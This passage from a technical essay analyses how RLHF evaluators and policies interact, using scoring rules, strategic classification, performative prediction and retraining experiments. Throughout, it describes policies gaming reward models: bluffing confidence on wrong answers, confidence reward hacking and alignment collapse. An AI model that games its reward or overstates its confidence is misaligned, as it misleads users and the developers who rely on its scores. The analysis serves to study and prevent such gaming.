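| 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.135 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Raising the lying cost from 0.3 to 0.9 triples a committed receiver's payoff but doesn't change an adapting receiver's. Without a lying cost (c = 0), however, a committed receiver still has to reject everything, as an adapting one does. Standard RLHF has no lying cost by default, so a developer can't fix this problem merely by committing to lower scores for confident answers.

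The receiver also has an incentive to break its commitment. Once the sender hedges all its wrong answers, the receiver could raise its payoff from 0.045 to 0.15 by accepting every confident answer. But once the sender learned of the change, it would bluff on every wrong answer, and the receiver would be worse off than before.

A reward model with fixed parameters keeps giving low scores to confident answers even when those answers are always correct. This would look like a mistake to its developers, who could retrain it. Ordinary retraining fits the scores to the quality of the latest outputs, so it would raise the scores for confident answers, and bluffing would be rewarded again.

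### Why truthful reporting needs commitment

In economics, mechanism design is the study of rules under which people with private information behave as the designer wants. The designer usually announces a rule first, and participants then respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on algorithms that account for people altering their data, describes the same order, with the designer committing to a decision rule before people decide what to report.

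The adviser game shows what the commitment contributes. The sender wants the receiver to overshoot the state by 0.1, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium if the receiver adapts. Suppose that the receiver commits to this rule for a report m:

choose m + 0.1, but never more than 0.9.

A sender that sees 0.5 wants the receiver to choose 0.6, and gets that by reporting 0.5. For states above 0.8, the sender wants a choice above 0.9, but no report can produce one. Truthful reporting is optimal in every state because the receiver already adds what the sender would have added.

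The receiver's average squared error is about 0.0087, compared with 0.0093 for the frozen receiver that takes reports at face value and 0.031 for the adapting receiver in the most informative equilibrium.

The rule works only if the receiver keeps to it. A receiver that hears a truthful report of 0.5 would rather choose 0.5 than 0.6. If the sender expects that, it reports 0.6 instead, and the adjustments described in the first section begin again.

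Economists call the general version of this idea the revelation principle. In standard settings, if a committed designer can achieve an outcome when participants report strategically, it can also achieve it with a rule that makes truthful reports optimal for them. The designer builds into the rule the distortions that participants would otherwise have introduced themselves. A designer that might later use the truth against participants can't offer them such a rule.

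### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, calls a scoring rule proper if the expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability matches the true one.

The Brier score is a common example. Suppose that a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and that the model states a confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer turns out to be correct and q² if it turns out to be wrong. On average it is

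0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The best choice is q = 0.7, with an average penalty of 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the penalty to 0.30, and claiming only 50% raises it to 0.25. The rule itself penalizes exaggeration, so honesty doesn't depend on a separate penalty for lying.

It does depend on the evaluator keeping the rule. Suppose that developers see that the model's stated confidence is now accurate, and decide to reward more confident answers because users prefer them. They add a bonus of 0.2q. The model's average score becomes

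0.2q − (q − 0.7)² − 0.21,

which is highest at q = 0.8. The developers added the bonus because high confidence had become a reliable sign of a good answer, and the bonus makes the model overstate its confidence by 0.1.

Rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right don't have this property. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) considers models that assign probabilities to a list of options. If such a model earns 1 for choosing the correct option and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is highest when it puts all its probability on the most likely option, even if that option is right only 70% of the time. The paper therefore predicts that this reward will produce overconfident models.

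Developers usually want correct answers as well as honest confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward by Damani and colleagues that encourages both. If the model states confidence q, a correct answer receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer receives −q². If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest, at p², when the model states q = p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

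The logarithmic score, which adds the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also proper, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no stated confidence earns about 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0. The *Guide* attributes the difference to the Brier score being bounded.

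A reward proven to work in theory can also fail in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied rewards that combine correctness with a confidence score, including versions in which the correctness reward varies with confidence, and found confidence reward hacking on practical datasets.

All these rules need an outcome that the evaluator can check. Mathematics problems with known answers provide one, but for many questions the only outcome is a judgment by a person or another model. The model then scores best by stating the probability that the judge will approve. If the judge approves of a certain kind of wrong answer 90% of the time, the scoring rule rewards the model for giving that answer with 90% confidence, even if the evaluator has committed to the rule.

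### Giving less weight to manipulable data

When the evaluator can't check outcomes, it has to infer quality from features that the sender can manipulate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes how much weight an evaluator should give to such features if it commits to its rule in advance. The paper's examples include search engines, which rank websites whose owners adjust the text to rank higher.

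In their model, each agent has a natural action η, which the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The designer sees the agent's actual action x and responds with an allocation y, such as a search ranking. If the designer gives x a weight w, then

x = η + mwγ

y = wx + a constant.

Here m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. Agents want a high y, so they inflate x more when x has more weight. The designer wants y close to η, and its loss is (y − η)².

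Gaming makes it hard to infer η from x because agents differ in how well they can game. If they all inflated x by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount and recover η exactly. Because they don't, a high x may come from a good website or from an owner who is skilled at manipulation.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which m is 1, natural action and gaming ability both have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. With the best choice of constant, the average loss works out as

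(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term arises because a low weight makes the allocation respond too little to real differences in quality, and the second because a high weight encourages manipulation. The loss after agents respond is as follows.

| Weight w | How the designer arrives at it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the data | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fits the rule to data from before anyone manipulated them | 1.00 |
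| 0.68 | Refits the rule until refitting no longer changes it | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best rule in advance | 0.29 |

A designer that ignores manipulation does no better here than one that ignores the data. Refitting removes most of the loss, and commitment reduces the remaining loss by about 9%.

At a weight of 0.68, the designer uses the data as well as possible, given how agents behave. Reducing the weight slightly does little direct harm, because that harm grows with the square of the reduction. But the reduction also makes agents manipulate less, and this benefit grows in proportion to the reduction, so it outweighs the harm when the reduction is small.

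As in the confident-answer example, the designer is tempted to change the weight after committing to it. When the designer commits to a weight of 0.59, the data become more reliable, and a regression on them gives a weight of about 0.74. Switching to that weight would reduce the loss to 0.26 until agents reacted, and then the loss would rise to 0.37, higher than before the designer committed.

A reward model fits this description if x stands for a feature such as length or confident wording and η for the real quality of the answer. There is only one policy, but it may be able to inflate the feature more on some prompts than on others, which would have the same effect as differences in gaming ability. A reward model fitted to fresh comparisons gives the feature as much weight as the latest outputs justify, while the committed rule gives it less. If there are several features, Frankel and Kartik's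 results suggest reducing the weight most on the ones that are easiest to manipulate.

Their result has exceptions. When signaling is easier for better agents, as in Spence's education game, an equilibrium can reveal quality exactly, and commitment then adds nothing. The result can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself, as a college might value the skill that lets students prepare for a test. In the numerical setting above, if that ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure, the committed weight should be higher than the one refitting produces. The same can happen if the designer wants a higher x for its own sake. This is often the case in training, because a stronger reward for thorough answers may produce answers that really are more thorough.

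The gain from commitment can be much larger than 9% when gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated, as they may be if online sellers who buy fake reviews tend to sell worse products. Frankel and Kartik show that, in an extreme case, the refitted rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfectly accurate.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested rules that account for manipulation in advance. They first reported the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and updated the results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

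The experiment imitated the apps that many Kenyans use to borrow money. These apps set loan amounts partly based on how applicants use their phones, which gives borrowers a reason to change their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in one day.

The experimenters recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented the experimenters from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them. In some weeks, payments didn't depend on phone use, which showed how people behaved without incentives.

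In other weeks, the app paid for a single behavior. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives the example of 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent in the evening. The experimenters chose the behaviors and amounts at random and used the responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to change. The number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during the workday.

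They then built two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence, each using at most three behaviors. The standard rule used ordinary statistical methods and assumed behavior would stay the same. The robust rule minimized the error expected after people responded to it. The weights for income, in US cents per action, were as follows. A higher cost means the behavior is harder to change.

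| Behavior | Standard rule | Robust rule | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.480 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

The robust rule keeps most of the standard rule's weight on calls, which are harder to change, and removes most of its weight on outgoing texts. In the model behind these estimates, the change in a behavior equals its weight divided by a measure of how hard it is to change. The standard rule's penalty on outgoing texts should therefore make a typical person send about 11 fewer texts a week, compared with about 3 fewer under the robust rule.

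In the final stage, people received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. The experimenters randomly assigned them to a standard or robust rule, and either disclosed the rule or kept it secret. Across all the characteristics, the typical error in the payments was:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

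When people knew the rule, the robust version had 11% less error than the standard one (p = 0.021), though the difference was not statistically significant for income alone. Disclosing the standard rule increased the error by 23%, while replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one increased it by only 9.3%.

These results show that allowing for manipulation can help with real people, but the effects were modest. The setting was difficult because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, even without manipulation. The model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, although its prediction for the robust rule was close.

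The experiment also compared commitment with ignoring manipulation, not with adapting to it, because the standard rule was never retrained on manipulated behavior. Björkegren and colleagues compared the robust rule with repeated retraining only in simulations based on their estimates. Retraining came close to the robust rule's performance after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but performance for intelligence eventually fell below its level before any retraining.

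### When manipulation costs are unknown

The Kenyan rules required estimates of how hard each behavior was to change. Podimata notes that researchers in this area generally assume the designer already knows this. For a language model, the difficulty of changing each behavior is mostly unknown. Confident wording is probably easier to add than correct reasoning, but developers have no list of estimates like the one for phone use.

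The penalties on a policy's claims also change during training, and developers set one of them, the KL penalty. In an earlier example, a false claim with a reward advantage of 3β rose from 5% of answers to 51%. If the developers then use the trained policy as the starting point for another round, the same advantage raises the claim's share to more than 95% of answers. An evaluator designed around the original policy would therefore rest on too low an estimate of how easily the new policy makes the claim.

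Rough estimates of manipulation costs may be enough. In a simulation from the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that manipulation was twice as costly as it really was, and ignored how changing one behavior affected the cost of changing another. The robust rule's squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 with the true costs and almost 4,000 for the standard rule. But they chose this simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the robust rule's advantage would often be smaller.

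They also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviors. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, the model predicted that a disclosed income rule based on the guesses would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. Nobody tested the guess-based rules on real participants.

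Frankel and Kartik show more generally that, starting from a rule that refitting no longer changes, a small enough reduction in the weight on manipulable data improves accuracy whatever the exact costs of manipulation are. In their numerical example, every weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 does better than the refitted rule, so a designer could miss the best weight by a fair margin and still gain. But the result assumes that the designer has already found the refitted rule and that the relationship between the weight and the amount of manipulation stays the same.

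Developers could also measure directly how hard each feature is to manipulate. They could reward a policy for one feature at a time in short training runs and record how much the feature changes, much as the Kenyan experimenters paid for one behavior at a time. According to the 2020 paper, such experiments are probably not feasible in many settings, but a developer can copy a policy and experiment on the copies, which isn't possible with borrowers. The experiments could start with a policy that already manipulates features, because the method also works when a rule is already in use, according to the 2026 appendix, provided that the experimenter randomly varies the reward for every behavior in the rule. Developers would have to repeat the measurements as the policy changed.

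Such measurements cover only the features that developers think to test. A policy may find an odd phrase that scores well for no good reason, much as an animal's signal can exploit a hidden preference in the receiver, and nobody will have estimated how hard the phrase is to produce. An evaluator that developers had committed to keeping fixed would go on rewarding the phrase, just as a neglected one would, until they gave up the commitment and retrained it.

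## Why retraining can settle, cycle or stall

Retraining corrects an evaluator's errors on the latest policy's outputs, and the next policy then trains against the corrected evaluator. If developers keep repeating these steps, the evaluator and policy may settle into a stable state or continue to cycle. Retraining can also stall, leaving an evaluator that no longer responds to the signal. The outcome depends largely on how much each model changes before the other is updated.

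### Retraining in the confident-answer example

Let the lying cost be 0.3 again. The policy gains by bluffing if the evaluator accepts more than 30% of confident answers, and the evaluator gains by accepting confident answers if the policy bluffs on fewer than half of its wrong answers. Suppose that in each round developers fully refit the evaluator to the latest outputs, then train the policy until it can do no better.

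The two sides then cycle through the best responses described earlier. In one round the evaluator accepts every confident answer and the policy bluffs on every wrong one, so the receiver's payoff is −0.15 per question. In the next round the evaluator rejects every confident answer and the policy is honest, so the receiver gets 0.

The average payoff is −0.075. This loss is half that from a frozen evaluator, but rejecting everything would do better. The loss comes from lag, because each evaluator is accurate for the policy that supplied its data but wrong about the policy that trains against it. If the receiver could apply each new evaluator to the old policy's outputs, the average payoff would be +0.075.

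Smaller updates reduce the loss. Suppose the acceptance rate moves by a fixed step each round, down if the policy bluffs and up if it is honest.

| Step | Acceptance rate alternates between | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | −0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.2 | −0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.31 and 0.29 | −0.0015 |

The receiver's average loss is 0.075 times the step, so retraining more gradually reduces the loss but does not produce a gain. With very small steps, the acceptance rate stays close to 0.3, the bluffing rate averages 0.5 and the receiver's payoff is close to 0, as in the equilibrium for an adapting receiver.

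The policy itself never settles in this example and still swings between bluffing on every wrong answer and bluffing on none, so what developers release depends on the round in which they stop. If they stop after a round at 29%, they release an honest policy. Users could then accept all its confident answers and gain 0.15 per question, because the policy no longer trains. If they stop one round later, they release a policy that bluffs on every wrong answer. The evaluator gives the bluffing policy a higher average score (0.31) than the honest one (0.17), so developers would need fresh judgments of the final outputs to tell which they had.

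Retraining stalls when there is no penalty for lying. Bluffing gets more reward than hedging at any acceptance rate above zero, so the evaluator keeps lowering that rate until it reaches zero. The policy then gets the same reward for a bluff as for a hedge, and neither side has a reason to change.

A KL penalty can prevent this if the starting policy is fairly honest. If that policy bluffs on 20% of its wrong answers, as before, and the evaluator accepts confident answers at rate a, the best policy's odds of bluffing on a wrong answer are 0.25 × e^(a/β). These odds are even when a is about 1.39β, so with β = 0.25 the evaluator can accept about 35% of confident answers before the policy bluffs on half of its wrong answers. The receiver's payoff is still 0 at that point, but the evaluator no longer ignores the signal.

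### Update speed and the order of play

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who uses a model to classify people, and people who change their data to get better results. The two sides update at different speeds. In game theory, the *leader* moves first and the *follower* responds. Most earlier research assumed that the decision-maker leads.

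Zrnic and colleagues argue that the slower side in effect leads, because the faster side has finished responding before the slower one moves again. In one of their examples, a spam filter stays in place for months, so spammers do best to write emails that get past it as it is. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers' success depends on the retrained filter, so they do best to choose emails with its reaction in mind. Zrnic and colleagues call the decision-maker *proactive* in the first case and *reactive* in the second.

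They prove a convergence result for each case, provided the gap in speed is large enough. With a proactive decision-maker, average loss approaches the loss of the best model it could commit to. With a reactive one, play approaches the outcome in which the people lead. In both cases the slower side must learn from the results after the other side reacts. The proactive decision-maker tries slightly altered models, waits for people to adapt, and moves in the direction that lowered its loss. The proof assumes that this loss is a convex function of the model, so every local minimum is also a global one. The people facing a reactive decision-maker must do as well on average as they could have done with any single fixed choice, given its reactions.

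Zrnic and colleagues also show that both sides can prefer the people to lead in logistic regression when people with a negative label can shift their features by a limited amount. In simulations, who led made no difference to the result when that limit was tight or when most people had a positive label.

Their linear-regression example illustrates the reason. Suppose people can shift a feature by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcome, and its correct weight is 1 if nobody shifts it. If the decision-maker leads, people shift the feature by all 2 units, and the best weight the decision-maker can set in anticipation is 0.2. People gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the manipulation adds 0.40 to the model's loss. If people lead, they know that a larger shift will lower the weight. They do best to shift the feature by 1, after which the model gives it a weight of 0.5. Their gain rises to 0.5, and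 the added loss falls to 0.25. This example depends on the model having no constant term, since a constant could subtract a shift that everybody makes.

In the confident-answer example, each side does better by committing to a strategy first. A sender that did so would bluff on just under half of its wrong answers, holding back only enough that the receiver still gained slightly by accepting every confident answer. The sender would get about 0.74 per question and the receiver almost nothing. If the receiver committed first, to an acceptance rate of 0.29, the sender would get about 0.17 and the receiver about 0.044.

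### Whether a policy in training can lead

In ordinary RLHF the evaluator stays fixed while the policy takes thousands of steps, so the evaluator is the slower side and could lead. But developers usually refit it to the data they have, without asking which evaluator would produce the best policy next. To lead in Zrnic and colleagues' sense, they would have to train a policy against each of several slightly different evaluators, collect judgments on the results, and move toward the evaluator that produced the best policy. In the confident-answer example, this search would end at an acceptance rate just below 0.3, whether it started above or below. With a large model, each trial would require a full training run.

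Now suppose developers retrain the evaluator after every small policy update, so the policy is the slower side. Being slower is not enough to lead if the policy's updates ignore how the evaluator will react. A policy that led would hold its bluffing rate just below 0.5, but a standard reinforcement learning algorithm increases whatever the current evaluator rewards. While the bluffing rate is below 0.5, the evaluator accepts every confident answer, a bluff gains 0.7, and the rate rises. Above 0.5, the evaluator rejects every confident answer, a bluff loses 0.3, and the rate falls. If each change is proportional to the gain or loss, the policy takes seven steps down for every three steps up, so the evaluator accepts confident answers about 30% of the time. The policy's average payoff is about 0.18, as in the hybrid equilibrium, instead of the 0.74 it could get by leading.

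Recent theory models training as a leader–follower game in both directions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the designer of the reward model the leader and the policy the follower, and describes reward hacking as a follower exploiting a badly specified commitment. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a method called STA-RLHF that reverses the roles. The first order fits a single training run, and the second fits the step in which developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs. (*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses similar terms for a game between two policies, which is a different problem.)

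Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out how a leading policy would differ from an ordinary one. When a policy produces an answer more often, it collects that answer's current score more often. It also changes the data for the next reward model. Standard training counts only the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that a leading policy would instead maximize, with the usual KL penalty,

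the answer's current score + the effect of having more such answers in the data on the policy's average score after refitting.

Suppose the reward model overrates an answer but the raters don't. If the policy produces that answer more often, the next reward model will score it lower, so a policy that accounts for this effect has less to gain from producing it. A policy that ignores the effect can keep moving to new errors as retraining corrects the old ones. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*.

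Calculating the second term exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so a small language-model experiment tested two approximations. One used the simulated rater's preferences to find overrated answers. The other compared the last two reward models and penalized answers that the newer one scored lower than the older one did. Another language model then compared each method's answers with those from standard iterated training on 817 questions that test truthfulness. It judged the first method's answers better on 440 questions, worse on 256 and tied on 121. For the second method, the counts were 242, 201 and 374.

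The second comparison is the fairer test, because the first method had information about the rater's preferences that standard training lacked when it chose answers. Its advantage is small, and each method was trained only once, so the difference could partly reflect chance. In a separate simulation with a small neural network, a larger reward model largely prevented collapse without any change to the policy's objective.

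Foresight also can't correct errors that raters share with the reward model. If raters overrate an answer, refitting leaves its score high, so the second term doesn't penalize it. The term can even reward answers that push later reward models toward higher scores. In the confident-answer example, foresight would only cut bluffing from all wrong answers to half of them.

### When retraining converges

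*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they predict. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. With a stable model, neither the designer nor the people responding to the model can do better by changing only their own choice. A designer who had to commit to a model before people responded would choose an optimal one.

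Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. Retraining converges to a forecast of about 0.77, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 0.9, although the chance of heads is then only 0.8. The higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170. It is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the loss the designer chose, and it is systematically too high.

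Their main theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and the curvature γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε × L / γ < 1.

Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most this number. If the number is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If the data react too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The evaluator in the confident-answer example alternates for the same reason.

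The model of manipulable data from the previous section shows how convergence can give way to a cycle. There, agents inflated their data more when the designer gave the data more weight. If the current weight is w, refitting to the latest data gives a new weight of

1 / (1 + m²w²),

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. With m = 1, weights starting from 1 go to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68. Retraining settles in this way for any m below 2. Above 2 it ends up alternating between two weights that add up to 1. With m = 3, the possible results are as follows.

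| How the designer sets the weight | Weight | Average loss once agents react |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the best rule in advance | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Moves halfway to the refitted weight each round | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Refits to data of which 60% never reacts | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refits fully to the latest data | 0.87 and 0.13 in turn | 3.00 |

Moving the weight only halfway to its refitted value each round stops the cycle almost at once, with weights of 1, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40. Pooling the data from all rounds also stops it, because each new round changes the total less than the one before. After ten refits on pooled data, the weight is 0.38 and still approaching 0.40.

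*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge despite greater sensitivity if part of the data does not change with the model, as the third row of the table illustrates. In RLHF, comparisons of human-written answers would be such data. They help retraining settle, but here it settles on too high a weight because most of the data come from people who aren't manipulating anything. The data that help retraining converge may therefore differ from the data needed for an accurate weight.

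A stable point may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to a unique stable model that has the highest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data it produces. The confident-answer example can also settle badly. Suppose the evaluator scores each answer by its estimated chance of being correct, instead of accepting or rejecting it. Confident answers always score at least 0.6, because that share is correct even if the policy always bluffs. Hedged answers score 0. With a lying cost of 0.3, the policy therefore gains by bluffing on every wrong answer. Refitting then gives confident answers a score of 0.6, and nothing changes after that. The evaluator is perfectly accurate on average, but the confident wording carries no information. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a similar general result, that a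 model can perfectly predict the distribution its predictions cause and still have an arbitrarily bad loss.

### Penalizing large scores

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences its own data. In Hardt's simplest case, the average outcome for an item is s + k × (the current score). Here s is a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the item's quality, and k is the strength of the feedback. If developers add a penalty of strength δ on large scores, the new score is

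(s + k × old score) / (1 + δ).

The score converges to s / (1 + δ − k) if k lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

For an evaluator that policies exploit, k would probably be negative, because a policy would put more effort into gaming the answers that score highest, and raters would then mark those answers down. If k is −1.5 and there is no penalty, each error changes sign and grows by half each round. With δ = 1, each error shrinks by a quarter each round, and the final score is s/3.5. The scores are too small but still in the right order. In RLHF, dividing every score by 3.5 has the same effect as making the KL penalty 3.5 times as strong, so developers could compensate by weakening that penalty.

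The scores are guaranteed to rank answers by quality only if the feedback is equally strong for all answers. Suppose one kind of answer has a quality of 1 and no feedback, while another has a quality of 0.8 and a k of 0.5, perhaps because raters also come to favor its style as policies learn to use it. With δ = 1, the worse kind ends up with the higher score, 0.53 against 0.50. Policies can manipulate some features far more easily than others, so equal feedback is a doubtful assumption for a reward model.

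### Cycles and collapse without a reward model

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when developers repeatedly train a policy directly on fresh comparisons, without a reward model. People's preferences stay the same, but the policy influences which answers they compare. Training penalizes departures from a reference policy, which developers may also replace with a more recent one.

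If preferences are circular, the policy can chase them indefinitely. Suppose that people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time with a probability of 80%. Let u be the strength of each update, let all comparisons come from the current policy, and let α run from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that developers replace every round. An equal mixture of the three answers is then unstable when

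α² + 0.03u² > 1.

With α = 0.5, the policy oscillates if u is above 5. With α = 1, it oscillates no matter how small the updates are, so small updates alone don't guarantee that training settles.

If people instead rank the answers consistently, replacing the reference every round drives all the probability to the top answer. This is probably the more common problem. Chen and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings of language-model answers and found circular preferences in 118 cases and a strong, consistent ranking in 4,924. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which makes circular preferences more likely than using a single standard would.

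Retraining the evaluator could stall if raters usually prefer confident wording and the policy stops hedging altogether. New comparisons would then no longer show how raters would judge hedged answers.

### What a convergence claim would need

Large networks don't meet the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, which requires a loss that curves upward in every direction. The standard loss for reward models is completely flat in at least one direction, because it depends only on differences between scores. A penalty on large parameters can remove that flat direction, but the loss of a neural network has other flat directions, and some in which it curves downward. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network with such a penalty at 81 points during training and found downward curvature at every one.

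In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) apply performative prediction to repeated RLHF and conclude that it generally violates the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. The KL penalty limits this effect, but their experiments used a coefficient of only 0.0001. At that strength, a change of 0.001 in the difference between two answers' scores changes their relative odds under the optimal policy by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Training usually stops well before it reaches the optimal policy, so the real change in policy is smaller, but nobody has derived an upper bound for it.

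The finite-sample version of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is infeasible for text. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption can fail if each policy starts from the previous one, because the same reward model can then lead to different policies depending on the starting point. Developers can avoid this problem by starting every round from the same base policy.

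Retraining may still converge when these conditions fail, but developers would have to show it by measurement. They could score a fixed set of answers with each successive evaluator and see how much the scores change. This is better than comparing parameters, because very different parameters can give the same scores. Hardt shows that, in the simplest case, developers can tell whether retraining will converge from the ratio of one change to the previous one. In the manipulable-data example with m = 1, the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.8 give a ratio of 0.3 / −0.5 = −0.6, so the changes are shrinking. With m = 3 and a starting weight of 0.45, the next weights are 0.354 and 0.470. The ratio is about −1.2, so the weights are moving away from the stable point.

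The fixed set would have to include answers from the newest policies, because an evaluator can give steady scores to old answers while new ones exploit it. Developers would also need to repeat the process from different starting evaluators, since a network may have several stable points. Even then, steady scores would not show that the answers were honest. In the example where confident answers settle at a score of 0.6, all of these checks would succeed even though the policy bluffed on every wrong answer. Detecting the bluffing requires comparing the policy's wording with whether its answers are correct.

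## What retraining experiments have found

Developers retrain the evaluators of large language models even though no theorem guarantees that retraining will converge. Wolf and colleagues trace the practice to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues. Bai's team used repeated rounds of retraining because their reward models had little data on high-scoring answers and were unreliable there.

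### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues made the first systematic study of overoptimization across several rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model replaced human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million.

In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model picked the better answer to each, and a new proxy learned from these choices. The policy then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and used eight random seeds for every version of the experiment except one, which had four seeds.

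In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, dropping below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains were small after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round, whichever method Wolf and colleagues used.

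Average scores can hide errors on the few answers that a proxy rates highest, and those answers have the most influence on training. So Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions became more alike early in training, then moved apart at high KL divergence. Retraining extended the range in which the evaluator was accurate, but a policy could still leave that range.

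They compared three ways of choosing the data for each new reward model. One used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, another used 1,000 sampled from all rounds, and the third used everything, which came to 4,000 by the last round. The differences suggest what each ingredient contributes:

- **Fresh data.** A reward model trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons did far better than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data.
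- **Old data.** Replacing some of the latest comparisons with older ones helped only slightly.
- **More data.** Keeping everything worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

Part of the advantage of pooling therefore comes from having four times as much data. A frozen reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the original policy would be a useful control. The first round may also be an unusually weak baseline, since Gao and colleagues' proxies needed more than 1,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

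Combining the reward models from different rounds was less effective with the small proxies, where averaging their scores or parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the data.

Results also depended on where each policy started. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, although it discarded whatever the last policy had learned. When each policy continued from the previous one, the second-round policy overoptimized again, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

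Wolf and colleagues partly attribute the failure to recover to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. A better evaluator can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces.

### Why old exploits can return

Suppose a reward model overrates both very long answers and answers that open by praising the question. The first policy learns to write very long answers. Raters mark these down, and the second reward model learns from their choices, so the second policy learns to open with praise instead. The third set of comparisons contains many answers that open with praise but few that are too long.

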